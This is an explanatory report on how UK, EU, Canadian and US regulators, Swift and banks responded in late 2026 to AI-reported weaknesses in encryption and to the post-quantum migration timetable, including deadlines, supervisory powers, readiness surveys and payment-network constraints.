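A week later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gave the views of its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system. The committee found that AI agents had become more sophisticated since July, as had open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It said this was making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". It was also concerned that many firms depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

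Encryption is an extreme case of such a shared dependency. If one bank's computers fail, its customers can often pay with a card from another bank, and shops can keep trading. But a practical way to forge RSA signatures would expose every bank that relies on them at once, so spreading business across several banks would not help much.

The report also treated the move to new encryption as one of several large investments that banks face. Business Quarter's *Bank presses lenders to accelerate encryption upgrades* (2026) lists the others as AI, tokenisation, and keeping critical services running through severe disruption. Tokenisation means recording assets such as bonds as digital tokens on a shared ledger. These projects compete for money and often for the same engineers, but they also overlap. A token's owner usually authorises a transfer with a digital signature, so a bank that builds a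 tokenised bond market using elliptic-curve signatures in 2027 will have more cryptography to replace later.

According to Business Quarter, the committee had already indicated that the most important financial firms should try to move faster than the NCSC's general timetable, but did not give a date.

The Bank then stressed the need for speed at an industry roundtable, which Clancy (2026) reported early on 30 November in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security*. Anthropic published the lattice papers that evening, and the NSA issued its advisory two days later, so the Bank was not reacting to either. The threat from quantum computers would be enough to explain its message. The Bank may also have heard the rumours then circulating or received a private warning, but there is no public evidence of a warning before the roundtable.

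### Katharine Braddick's evidence to Parliament

On 1 December Katharine Braddick, chief executive of the PRA and a deputy governor of the Bank, spoke to the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy. She told them that regulators were concerned about recent cryptographic research and what it could mean for financial firms, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026). The regulators wanted banks and insurers to have contingency plans in case weaknesses emerged in their cryptography.

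A bank could be on course to meet every NCSC milestone and still not know how it would authorise payments if a signature algorithm failed the following spring. Braddick's request therefore created new work for any firm that had treated encryption purely as a long-term upgrade.

Asking for an emergency plan was also reasonable even though no one yet knew how serious the AI findings were, because a plan takes little effort to prepare and doesn't depend on which algorithm fails. The lattice papers had not broken any encryption in use, as the NCSC said that same day.

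### The first meeting of the Systemic Resilience Council

Braddick also told the committee that the Bank's new Systemic Resilience Council would meet for the first time the next day. The council brings regulators together with senior people from financial firms and the companies that run the sector's infrastructure, such as payment systems. The Bank had outlined plans for the council in the November report, to coordinate the response to risks that no firm can handle alone.

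The meeting on 2 December was private. Two days later Reuters reported, citing two people briefed on the discussions, that the Bank had told lenders to adopt post-quantum cryptography as soon as possible. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Presses Lenders to Adopt Post-Quantum Cryptography Fast* (2026) and articles from several other outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on Reuters and so add no further evidence. The account is believable because it matches what the Bank had said at the roundtable. It does not establish whether the Bank gave lenders a private target date or told them anything about the undisclosed weaknesses.

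The News International's *Bank of England urges lenders to upgrade quantum security without delay* (2026) says the effort should cover financial infrastructure, retail and wholesale lenders, and essential suppliers such as cloud companies. Including all three makes sense because banks can't complete the upgrade separately. If 30 banks exchange signed payment messages and 29 switch to ML-DSA, those 29 must still accept old signatures from the thirtieth or stop taking its payments. As long as they accept them, anyone who can forge the old signatures can pose as that bank. The group is therefore not safe until its slowest member upgrades, and a bank that upgrades early gets only part of the benefit.

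A council can help by getting all 30 to agree on a date for switching off the old algorithm, and by putting joint pressure on a supplier that would ignore a request from one small building society. The council appears to have no formal powers of its own. Business Quarter reports that the council's job is to help set shared priorities for resilience, and that nobody has publicly set a new timetable or legal deadline. If a bank refused to cooperate, the regulators on the council would have to use the powers they already hold.

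### The NCSC's dates

The NCSC's timetable dates from 20 March 2025, well before the AI findings. *pqc migration roadmap unveiled* divides the migration into three phases. Organisations have until 2028 to identify which systems need new encryption and write a migration plan. They should complete the high-priority upgrades by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

News reports disagree about what "by 2031" means. Business Quarter put the deadline at the end of 2031, while Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, put it at the end of 2030. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) gives the date in the NCSC's latest statement as 1 January 2031, so Martin is right and firms have a year less than Business Quarter reported. The NCSC's date is one day after the US deadline for key agreement in the most important federal systems.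 If the NCSC's 2028 deadline also falls on 1 January, firms had about 13 months left in December 2026 to complete their inventories and plans, compared with 25 months if it falls at the end of that year.

The NCSC made three statements in three days. On 1 December it responded to the lattice papers, saying that a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, advised organisations to keep to the existing timetable and budget for the work.

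The next day, after the NSA's advisory, the NCSC called for "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines", but also for "a measured approach". According to KBY Technologies, it was addressing organisations with high-value data, critical systems or complicated technical dependencies, a description that fits any large bank. It asked them to act now by adopting its recommended post-quantum settings for TLS and finding out what their cloud providers were planning.

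On 3 December Whitehouse explained to journalists why the tone had changed. Martin reports that Whitehouse confirmed a discovery affecting algorithms in current use, separate from Anthropic's published research, and called it "new" and "valid". The NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. OpenAI and Anthropic answered those questions two days later.

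The NCSC kept the same dates but expected organisations to take them more seriously. Whitehouse thought some organisations might be treating the deadlines as looser than the NCSC meant. "These aren't optional," he told the journalists. He said firms could no longer defend a delay by arguing that quantum computers able to break encryption "may never turn up". His reasoning is strongest if somebody could exploit the discovery without a quantum computer, which he declined to confirm. Even so, a board that postponed the work because it doubted the quantum forecasts now has another danger to consider.

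A large bank has reason to act urgently even though the main deadline is four years away, because finding every use of cryptography can take more than a year and suppliers may need several more to deliver replacements. A bank that waits until 2028 to start its inventory has little chance of upgrading its most important systems by January 2031. But this was already true in October. If the discovery has shortened the time available, keeping the same date means accepting more risk, and the NCSC has not explained publicly why it is willing to do so. As in the US, the reason may be that the threat is limited to a few targets, or that banks couldn't meet an earlier date.

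Whitehouse gave some support to the first explanation. He saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". He said the public "should not worry about their bank account security". Banks still have reasons to hurry, so this doesn't contradict the Bank's message to lenders. A foreign government would gain little from emptying one customer's account, but it might want to read a bank's records of payments to defence companies, or to disrupt a payment system during a conflict.

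He also said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get the improvement without any effort. Cloudflare's worldwide figure is similar, at 73%. He was presumably talking about key agreement, because websites still prove their identity with the older signatures. A figure for internet traffic is also of little use in assessing the hardware security modules and private networks that banks use to authorise payments among themselves.

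The third statement, the NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026), warned that cryptography "is developing more quickly than we are used to". The NCSC expects at least two rounds of changes. KBY Technologies explains that organisations first add the new algorithms and later remove the old ones. A payment program with RSA written into its code may therefore need rewriting twice. Small businesses have less to do, since the NCSC expects most of the change to reach them through their suppliers' updates.

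### What supervisors can require

Britain's operational resilience rules require a bank to identify its important business services, such as customer payments, and to set a limit on how long each could be out of action before the harm became intolerable. The bank must then test whether it could stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The rules don't specify which encryption banks should use or when to replace it. They took effect in March 2022, and firms had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could meet their limits.

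A supervisor can use these rules to ask a bank about encryption. Suppose the bank has decided it can interrupt large business payments for no more than two days. It handles 20,000 of them a day, but if its digital signatures stopped being trustworthy, its staff could confirm only 1,000 a day by phone. After two days they would have cleared 2,000 payments out of 40,000. The supervisor could tell the bank to fix this, perhaps with a substitute algorithm ready to switch on, or at least an agreed order for handling the most urgent payments.

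A bank might once have argued that the sudden failure of a major algorithm was severe but not plausible. That is much harder to argue now that the NCSC, the government's cyber agency, has confirmed a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use. Its statement may therefore have made the existing rules more demanding without any change to their wording. It also gives more weight to Braddick's request for contingency plans, because a firm that ignored the request would struggle to show that it had tested the right scenarios.

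| Body | Whom it can influence | What it can do about old encryption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NCSC | All organisations | Publish advice and target dates |
| Systemic Resilience Council | Its members | Agree on shared priorities |
| Financial Policy Committee | The PRA and the FCA | Make recommendations that they must follow or explain why not |
| PRA | Banks, building societies, insurers and the largest investment firms | Demand information, order an expert review, impose requirements on a firm, fine it |
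| FCA | The same firms' treatment of customers, and many smaller firms | Much the same as the PRA |
| Bank of England | Operators of major payment, clearing and settlement systems | Set requirements for those systems |

The PRA could go further with an individual bank. It can order a review by outside experts at the bank's expense and impose requirements, which could include replacing a particular system by a set date. To give every bank the same deadline, it would normally have to consult on a new rule first, which takes months. The Bank of England could act through the payment systems it oversees. If a system's operator refused messages with old signatures after a certain date, every member would have to upgrade or lose access, regardless of the NCSC's timetable.

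Suppliers are harder to regulate than banks. A bank remains responsible for a service that another company runs, so a supervisor can ask what the bank will do if its cloud provider is late. Since January 2025 the regulators have also been able to set requirements for suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. That power doesn't cover every maker of security modules or payment terminals, and the regulators can't make a foreign manufacturer finish a product sooner.

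Supervisors also punish banks for changing their systems badly. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. The bank didn't fully return to normal until December. The PRA and the FCA fined it £48.65 million in 2022, and the PRA later fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the main supplier properly. Bank executives who are told to act "as soon as possible" are likely to remember this. The risk from a rushed migration is well documented, but the public knows very little about the risk from the undisclosed weaknesses.

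On 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee called for urgent regulation (Politics Home, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026). A legal deadline would help security teams compete with AI and tokenisation projects for money, and it would stop one slow bank from holding up the others. But if the deadline came before suppliers had working products, banks would have to choose between breaking the law and installing something they hadn't properly tested. A legal duty to complete the inventory and the contingency plan by 2028 would be easier to justify, since banks can do most of that work with the equipment they already have.

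## The European Central Bank, Canada and other authorities

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. The ECB pressed banks about AI several times in 2026, mainly because criminals could use AI to break into computer systems. In July it promised a letter on encryption because of quantum computers, and it was still preparing that letter in early December. Canada's cyber agency published guidance on 5 December that gave AI as a reason to prepare new encryption, but it kept its existing dates.

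### The letter of 7 July

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of about 110 banks on 7 July. It was the first such letter on the ECB's website in more than four years, according to *The ECB’s AI Cybersecurity Letter to Banks Is Also a Quantum Announcement* (2026). In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) warned that new AI models could find flaws in software and write working attacks at "unprecedented speed", which leaves banks less time to fix the flaws.

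Each bank had until 31 October to submit an action plan with a budget, named responsibilities and dates. In the short term, the ECB wanted faster patching, better intruder detection and checks on suppliers. Later work would include replacing outdated technology and practising recovery from attacks. To free up staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. The law firm Linklaters, in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), describes the short-term priorities as a response to "Mythos-class" models, named after the Claude model that found the weakness in HAWK.

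The six areas Buch listed for the plans did not include encryption, so a bank could submit a complete plan without naming any algorithm it uses. Some of the work would still help with a migration. For example, a bank that replaces an unsupported payment server to make patching easier can require the new one to run ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Encryption came up only in the letter's last paragraph, where Buch attributed the danger to quantum computing. Buch wrote that adopting post-quantum cryptography might take longer than the other work but "must start now", and that the ECB would send a separate letter "in due course". In July it was reasonable to treat AI as a threat to software and quantum computers as the threat to the mathematics behind encryption, but that division no longer held once AI companies had reported mathematical weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

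The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system, published a warning about the same AI models on the same day. It welcomed Buch's letter and promised to reassess the danger in its quarterly reviews, where it could also consider encryption.

### What the supervisors found in the autumn

The ECB examines each large bank every year, scores its risks and can order it to hold more capital. The latest review found deficiencies in cybersecurity and IT at 92% of lenders and gave poor scores to nearly three-quarters (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

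A deficiency can be anything from incomplete paperwork to an unpatched server, so the 92% figure is less alarming than it looks. The scores are more worrying. They cover cyber and IT risk in general, so they don't measure how many banks use weak encryption, but a bank that can't keep an accurate list of its servers will struggle to list the cryptography running on them.

In a briefing sent on 9 November, *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), the ECB told the euro area's finance ministers that the most advanced AI models were making it "quicker and cheaper" to find and exploit vulnerabilities in IT systems. It had begun assessing the banks' action plans and intended to share examples of good practice.

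The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), which guide what its supervisors examine in those years, ten days later. On 1 December it took part in the European Parliament's *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs* (2026). Both came before the NSA's advisory of 2 December, so neither can show how the ECB responded to it.

Buch spoke again on 7 December, five days after the advisory. According to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026), the ECB was still assessing the action plans and would share its findings with the banks. The article covers software attacks and banks' dependence on technology companies, but doesn't mention encryption. It reports that outside suppliers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks. Many of these suppliers are based outside the EU, which also matters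 for encryption because a bank in Milan may have to wait for an American company to update its security modules.

### The second letter

The ECB was preparing to press the heads of the largest banks to speed up their work on encryption and report their progress, according to one person familiar with the plan. The claim appears in *Banks prepare to pay a cyber bill of billions of dollars* (Arnold, Foy and colleagues, 2026), a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Kardampikis's *ECB* (2026), a Greek report of 4 December, adds that banks would have to give specific evidence of their readiness, but it relies on the same Financial Times reporting. In public, the ECB told the Financial Times only that it was closely monitoring what advanced AI and quantum technology could mean for banks and financial infrastructure.

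Buch had promised a letter on encryption in July, so the ECB would probably have sent one even if AI companies had found nothing. The AI findings may have affected the letter's timing and tone.

Many banks will have little progress to report. The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, surveyed 85 of them in 2026. Arnold and colleagues report that only 8%, about seven banks, had an operational roadmap for moving to post-quantum cryptography. Euronews' *Bitcoin and banks face AI encryption threat* (2026) describes this as having an upgrade plan "up and running", so some of the other 78 may have plans they haven't started to carry out. For a bank with no plan, the letter's most useful effect might be that the board has to approve one before the bank can answer.

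The ECB also has its own systems to upgrade. With the euro area's national central banks, it runs the TARGET services, which settle large payments between banks, instant payments and securities trades. In September they launched Pontes, which lets financial firms settle trades in tokenised assets using central bank money. Like the Bank of England, they could push banks to upgrade by setting a date after which TARGET rejects old signatures, but they would first need to test the new signatures with every member.

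### What EU law requires

Buch's letter relied on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. Unlike Britain's operational resilience rules, DORA and its detailed rules explicitly cover cryptography. A bank must have a written policy for encrypting stored data and data sent over networks. It must protect its secret keys from the time it creates them until it destroys them. It must also keep a register of certificates and the devices that store them, for at least its most important systems, and renew certificates before they expire.

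A bank that complies therefore already has part of a cryptographic inventory. For instance, the register would list the certificate on its payment website but wouldn't necessarily show which key-agreement method a program uses to send data to a branch.

DORA's rules don't name any algorithms or set a date for post-quantum cryptography. But a bank's policy must provide for changing its cryptography when developments in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, make that necessary. This applies whether the development comes from a person, an AI model or a quantum computer. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported would count, although banks don't yet know which algorithms to change.

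A bank that can't change an algorithm must reduce the risk in other ways, monitor the system and record its reasons. Suppose a bank's security modules can't create ML-DSA signatures until the manufacturer releases an update in 2028. Until then, the bank could accept payment orders only over a separately protected connection and phone customers to confirm the largest ones. A supervisor could ask for the written explanation and question whether these measures were enough.

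The ECB could enforce the request about encryption in its July letter, although the letter was not a binding order. If a bank ignored the letter, the ECB could issue a formal decision and then charge the bank up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it failed to comply, for up to six months. A bank with a turnover of €10 million a day could have to pay up to €500,000 a day.

DORA also lets the EU's financial authorities oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms depend on, such as large cloud companies. They can fine a supplier that refuses to provide information, but they can only recommend changes to its security. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using a supplier that hasn't dealt with the risks, though a bank might need years to move its systems to another cloud company.

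### Canada's guidance

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, the counterpart of the NSA and GCHQ. It published its guidance on 5 December, the same day OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed their findings. It told Canadians that online banking, government services and private messages had not "suddenly become unsafe", and that they could keep trusting the encryption they use.

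The Canadian centre found no evidence that AI had "broadly compromised modern encryption". Like the US agencies' denial of an "immediate and widespread threat", this doesn't rule out a weakness that affects only some systems. The centre used softer wording than the US agencies, which had confirmed discoveries that affected cryptography in current use. It wrote that recent research "could affect" some types of cryptography, and didn't mention the undisclosed weaknesses.

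The centre advised individuals to keep their devices updated and turn on multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. Somebody who recorded a login and later decrypted the password couldn't open the account with the password alone. But multifactor authentication wouldn't protect a medical file in the same recording. The centre acknowledged this problem in its advice to organisations, warning that information which must stay private for many years "may already be at risk". Its reassurance is therefore more convincing for everyday banking than for long-lived secrets.

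It gave organisations five actions:

- Put an executive in charge, and include post-quantum cryptography in budgets and purchasing.
- Make an inventory of vulnerable cryptography, including in suppliers' products.
- Decide which systems to upgrade first.
- Ask suppliers about their plans.
- Build cryptographic agility.

The Canadian centre started with the executive rather than the inventory, which came first on the NSA's list. That order is sensible for a large organisation because a security team can list 3,000 uses of RSA but can't make the payments department test new software or persuade the purchasing department to reject a cheaper product that lacks ML-DSA. Someone senior has to settle those disputes, or the inventory will be out of date before anyone acts on it.

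Where post-quantum products aren't available yet, the centre recommends using its approved older algorithms at high security levels, a stopgap similar to the NSA's.

### Demands on suppliers

The centre also wants equipment manufacturers and service providers to adopt the approved post-quantum algorithms, design products whose algorithms can be changed through an update, and publish their plans, including when support for each product will end. It says they should include the new algorithms in new models and offer post-quantum updates for products that customers already own.

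Updates to existing products may be the hardest part to agree on, because a manufacturer can often earn more by selling a replacement. If a shop chain owns 10,000 payment terminals and a new one costs $300, an update could save the chain up to $3 million, but the manufacturer would lose those sales and have to pay for testing. The old terminals may also have too little memory for the update. The Canadian guidance doesn't oblige the manufacturer to help, so customers need to put updates in the contract before they buy.

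The EU will go further with its Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027. Makers of most products with digital components will have to protect data with up-to-date methods such as encryption and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The act doesn't specifically require post-quantum cryptography, and a manufacturer might argue that replacing an algorithm is an upgrade rather than a security repair. Most of the requirements also don't apply to products already on the market by that date unless somebody substantially changes them. A bank that buys terminals in early 2027 would therefore still need a contract that requires the manufacturer to provide the updates.

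### The dates outside Britain and the United States

Most of the dates that authorities have set for migration are a response to quantum computers and predate the AI findings.

| Authority | Most important systems | Other systems | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU governments' roadmap | End of 2030 | End of 2035 for medium-risk systems | Recommendation |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | End of 2031 | End of 2035 | Guidance |
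| G7 cyber experts, for finance | 2031 | 2035 | Target |
| Australia's cyber agency | End of 2030 | End of 2030 | Government security guidance |

EU governments published their roadmap in June 2025. Under it, every member state should have a national plan and have started the first steps by the end of 2026. That deadline falls about four weeks after the NSA's advisory. For low-risk systems, the goal is only to upgrade as many as feasible by the end of 2035. The roadmap doesn't bind banks, but supervisors can use its dates to judge whether a bank's plan is too slow.

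In its December guidance, the Canadian centre wrote that organisations should finish their high-priority systems "by 2031", and its earlier roadmap sets the deadline at the end of that year. The British cyber agency uses the same words to mean 1 January 2031. A bank that operates in both countries and plans for the Canadian date could miss the British one by a year. The Canadian centre kept its dates but told organisations to move faster "where risks warrant it", particularly for sensitive information and systems that take a long time to upgrade.

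Australia has the strictest date for ordinary systems. Its cyber agency decided in 2024 that RSA and elliptic curves should not be used after 2030, with no extra five years for less important systems. Manufacturers that want to sell to the Australian government will need suitable products by then, and they can sell the same products to other customers. But the Australian deadline doesn't prove that banks elsewhere could finish by 2030.

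Hong Kong's experience suggests that many banks would struggle. In 2026 its monetary authority gave the banking sector a first score of 2.3 out of 10 for quantum readiness and found that half of banks had no formal plans, according to Arnold and colleagues. The score covers only quantum computers, but a bank without a plan is equally unprepared for AI finding a weakness in encryption.

Central banks and regulators may also have avoided bringing the targets forward for fear of causing panic, a concern that people familiar with the matter described to Arnold and colleagues. Cost may matter too. Boston Consulting Group estimates that a compressed migration could cost banks worldwide $25 billion, compared with about $12 billion for a more orderly one. The firm sells advice on such projects, but rushed work could plausibly cost more, since banks would compete for the same few specialists and replace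 equipment before it wore out.

If regulators left their dates unchanged partly for fear of causing panic, those dates are weak evidence that they consider the threat distant. They might privately want banks to finish by 2029 while leaving 2031 or 2035 on their websites. The ECB can tell the largest banks this in a letter or a meeting, but a small savings bank that it doesn't directly supervise may see only the published date and budget for that.

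## Banks, payment networks and their US regulators

Executives at several British and European banks accepted in early December that they would have to upgrade their encryption faster. Some told Arnold and colleagues that they would probably need several months just to understand the new threat and decide how to respond.

Banks share payment systems with other institutions, so they can't decide alone how fast to move to post-quantum cryptography. Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other firms, sets many of their deadlines. It plans to offer a post-quantum-ready network at the end of July 2027, a month after OpenAI and Anthropic intend to finish their own migration.

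### What banks said after the warnings

A bank can start its inventory before it knows which algorithms are affected, so spending several months assessing the threat first will delay the work unnecessarily.

Banks and their investors also worry about cost. A prominent investor in European banks told Arnold and colleagues that cybersecurity costs could cancel out the savings banks expect from AI. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorganChase, likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Dimon was talking about AI threats in general, and his comparison fits encryption less well, because the weaknesses existed before AI companies found them and anyone can use ML-KEM and ML-DSA for free. Most of the money spent on a migration would go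 to engineers, software suppliers and the makers of security modules.

These remarks included no dates or budgets, but that doesn't mean banks were doing nothing. They have good reason to keep such details private, since a published list of systems that still use RSA would show attackers where to start.

### Pilots and plans from before October

Some banks had started changing their encryption because of quantum computers. Gayton (2026) reported on 17 September, in *LGT advances post-quantum migration with banking pilot*, that LGT, a private bank owned by Liechtenstein's princely family, had tested hybrid key exchange on its live online banking service without disrupting customers. LGT presented the pilot at an event run by DigiCert, which sells digital certificates. Hybrid key exchange doesn't replace the signatures that authorise payments, though.

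Peter Bordow, Wells Fargo's managing director for quantum security, also chairs a working group on post-quantum cryptography at FS-ISAC, the financial sector's body for sharing threat information. In American Banker's *Why banks must treat quantum threats as a present risk*, Deepak Behal, an information security officer at Capital One, says banks must first locate every piece of vulnerable encryption, including in the cloud and at suppliers. This is advice to other banks and doesn't show how far Capital One has got with its own list. In Singapore, UOB's security chief, Tobias Gondrom, said the bank had identified the change as an emerging risk years ago, so it could plan earlier (The Asian Banker's *Building resilience for a quantum ready financial system*).

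FS-ISAC called for a worldwide timetable in September 2025. Staff from TD, Bank of Montreal, Scotiabank and other institutions contributed to its *Post Quantum Cryptography Timelines* (2025). According to American Banker's *FS-ISAC*, the paper treats 2030–31 as the "critical transition point" and 2035 as the end date. In October, GFMA (2025), a global trade body for banks and investment firms, also told its industry to start preparing at once.

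The preparation both groups recommended is useful against any threat to encryption, but their dates depend on forecasts about quantum computers, which have also changed. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2026 that an attack would need 10,000 to 20,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Experts had previously suggested millions. According to *AI Raises Specter of a Cryptographic Y2K* (Daly, 2026), IBM expects to reach that range as early as 2029 or 2030.

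### How many banks are ready

Surveys suggest that most banks had a long way to go before the December warnings.

| Source | Who it covers | Date | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Banking Authority | 85 EU banks | 2026 | 8% had an operational roadmap |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Hong Kong's banking sector | 2026 | Readiness score of 2.3 out of 10; half of banks had no formal plan |
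| Deloitte | Swiss financial institutions | 2026 | 8% had a roadmap |
| Gartner | Companies that work with Gartner, in all industries | December 2026 | About 15% had set aside money and begun migrating |

The figure in Deloitte's *Post-Quantum Readiness for Swiss Financial Institutions* probably comes from a survey by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA questioned 60 banks, insurers, fund managers and market operators between November 2025 and January 2026, according to *FINMA Quantum Guidance Puts a Mid-2027 Date on Swiss PQC Roadmaps* (2026). If the figure does come from that survey, only about five of the 60 had a roadmap.

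Gartner's figure, from its analyst Mark Horvath in Daly's article, is higher even though it counts only companies that have started work. Firms that pay for technology advice may be better prepared than average, and many of them aren't banks. Companies that sell migration products tend to report less progress. Keyfactor's *Post-Quantum Readiness for FinServ*, for example, says that fewer than 3% of financial institutions have begun "substantive migration", citing unnamed industry surveys. Keyfactor sells certificate-management software, so its figure needs better support.

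All these surveys covered a planned move to new encryption, and the share of banks ready for a sudden failure of existing encryption may be even lower.

### One payment from Ohio to Milan

Suppose a machine-tool maker in Ohio owes €80,000 to a supplier in Milan. The company's finance director approves the payment on its bank's website. The Ohio bank keeps its euros in an account at a bank in Frankfurt, so it signs a message asking that bank to pay and sends it through Swift. The Frankfurt bank sends a signed order to TARGET, the settlement system of the euro area's central banks, which moves the money to the supplier's bank in Milan. That bank then credits the supplier.

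The Ohio bank can upgrade its own website, but Swift decides which signatures its network accepts, and the central banks decide for TARGET. If the bank started signing its Swift messages with ML-DSA before the network could handle those signatures, the supplier wouldn't get paid.

Each step can use a different algorithm, as long as everyone in that step supports it. The payment is only as safe as its weakest step. If TARGET still accepted RSA after somebody had broken it, a thief with access to the system could forge the Frankfurt bank's order, and the Ohio bank's ML-DSA signature would not prevent it.

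The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested post-quantum digital signatures on the TARGET payment system in 2025. *Payments and the Race to Quantum Safety / Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, from a consultant's website, describes trial payments between the central banks of Italy, France and Germany that used an earlier version of ML-DSA. The system processed the valid payments and rejected those with invalid signatures.

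The trial also exposed problems with the new signatures' size and speed. Each took up 3,293 bytes instead of 256, more than some of the software had room for. Checking one took 210 milliseconds on average instead of 28, so a program checking messages one at a time could handle about 17,000 an hour instead of 128,000. A modern processor can do the calculations for either kind of signature in under a millisecond, so other parts of the software probably accounted for most of the time, and engineers may be able to eliminate much of it.

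In one test, TARGET verified a payment's signature but couldn't settle the payment because its records lacked the matching certificate. The central banks would need to add new certificates for every participant before switching.

TARGET's signature-checking software could also handle only one algorithm, so the testers sent RSA and post-quantum messages to separate programs. Without this workaround, every bank in the system would have to switch at once. Hybrid signatures would need more extensive changes, and banks would have to agree on which algorithms to combine. If the Frankfurt bank paired ML-DSA with RSA but the system expected ML-DSA with an elliptic curve, the payment would fail. A panellist quoted by The Asian Banker warned that "uncoordinated hybrid deployments" could disrupt payment networks in this way.

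Card networks have even less room for large signatures. Their usual message format allows at most about 256 bytes for authentication data, roughly a tenth the size of the smallest ML-DSA signature. FS-ISAC suggested the NSA's CNSA 2.0 list as a possible model for finance because clear requirements help suppliers prepare, but the list allows only the version of ML-DSA with the largest signatures.

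Most card payments don't rely on such signatures. The card shares a secret key with the bank that issued it and uses the key to compute a code, which the bank checks online. Someone who broke RSA or elliptic curves still couldn't forge that code. Terminals that work offline, such as those on aircraft, are more vulnerable because they use public-key signatures to check that a card is genuine. In October 2022 Mastercard approved the first contactless cards designed to resist quantum computers, but these rely mainly on AES, so they don't solve how to fit post-quantum signatures on a card.

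### Swift's timetable

Banks connect to Swift through software that Swift updates in numbered releases.

| Date | What Swift plans |
| --- | --- |
| 31 January 2027 | End support for releases 7.7 and 7.8 |
| End of July 2027 | Make release 8.0 available |
| End of October 2028 | End support for release 7.9, if 8.0 arrives on time |
| 2030 | Support its users' migration to post-quantum cryptography by this date |

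Swift had announced by October 2025 that its upgraded network would be ready for post-quantum cryptography in 2027 and that users would have 15 months to move to it, so the timetable isn't a response to the AI findings. Release 8.0 is mandatory, but banks can't upgrade to it directly from 7.7, according to Swift's *Release 7.9*, so most will have to install 7.9 first. Swift's *Release 7.7* gives the January date for the end of support for 7.7. A bank still using that version when the NSA issued its advisory therefore had less than nine weeks to upgrade, and it will have to upgrade again by late 2028.

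Swift has postponed other deadlines when its users needed more time. It extended support for version 7.7 by a year so they could concentrate on replacing security modules and changing message formats. In 2026 it also agreed to users' request to postpone a deadline for putting addresses in a standard format. Swift is a cooperative owned by its members, so it is unlikely to keep a deadline that most of them can't meet.

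Swift may also go on accepting old signatures well after July 2027, and its users won't be fully protected against forgery until it stops.

Hardware may be less of an obstacle. From November 2025, Swift required users who run their own security modules to install a new model made by Thales, which has released software that adds the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA to that family of modules. But as of early 2026, no security module had a certificate that covered post-quantum algorithms at the level many banks need, and the consultant expected the first in 2027.

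Swift also requires each user to declare every year whether it complies with a list of security controls. BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026* explains that users now have to protect new connections between their Swift equipment and their internal payment systems, normally with strong encryption. Older connections are due to follow in 2028. If a bank admits to falling short, Swift informs its supervisor and lets other banks see the result, but doesn't disconnect the bank. Swift expects users to apply the existing controls more urgently because of AI threats, but it hasn't added separate controls for those threats.

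These internal connections matter because a thief can steal money without breaking any encryption. In 2016 hackers got into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank, sent nearly $1 billion of fraudulent payment orders over Swift, and stole $81 million. Someone who could forge signatures would still need access to Swift's private network, so better internal security can reduce the danger while banks wait for release 8.0.

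### What US regulators require

Three federal agencies supervise US banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). At the end of May, US regulators had set no formal expectations about AI and cyber risk, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026). The NSA issued its warning about encryption more than six months later.

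Federal security standards already tell banks to consider encrypting customers' data and to adjust their protection as technology and threats change. New York's financial regulator requires the firms it licenses to have a written encryption policy that meets industry standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires stock exchanges and clearing houses to keep their most important systems secure and resilient. These older rules don't set a date for post-quantum cryptography, but a bank that ignored a well-documented flaw in RSA would have trouble showing that it complied.

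Banks also have to tell their regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*). A bank would have to report a halt in payments caused by forged signatures, but news that an algorithm is weak wouldn't trigger the rule, so regulators can't rely on these reports to learn which banks are exposed.

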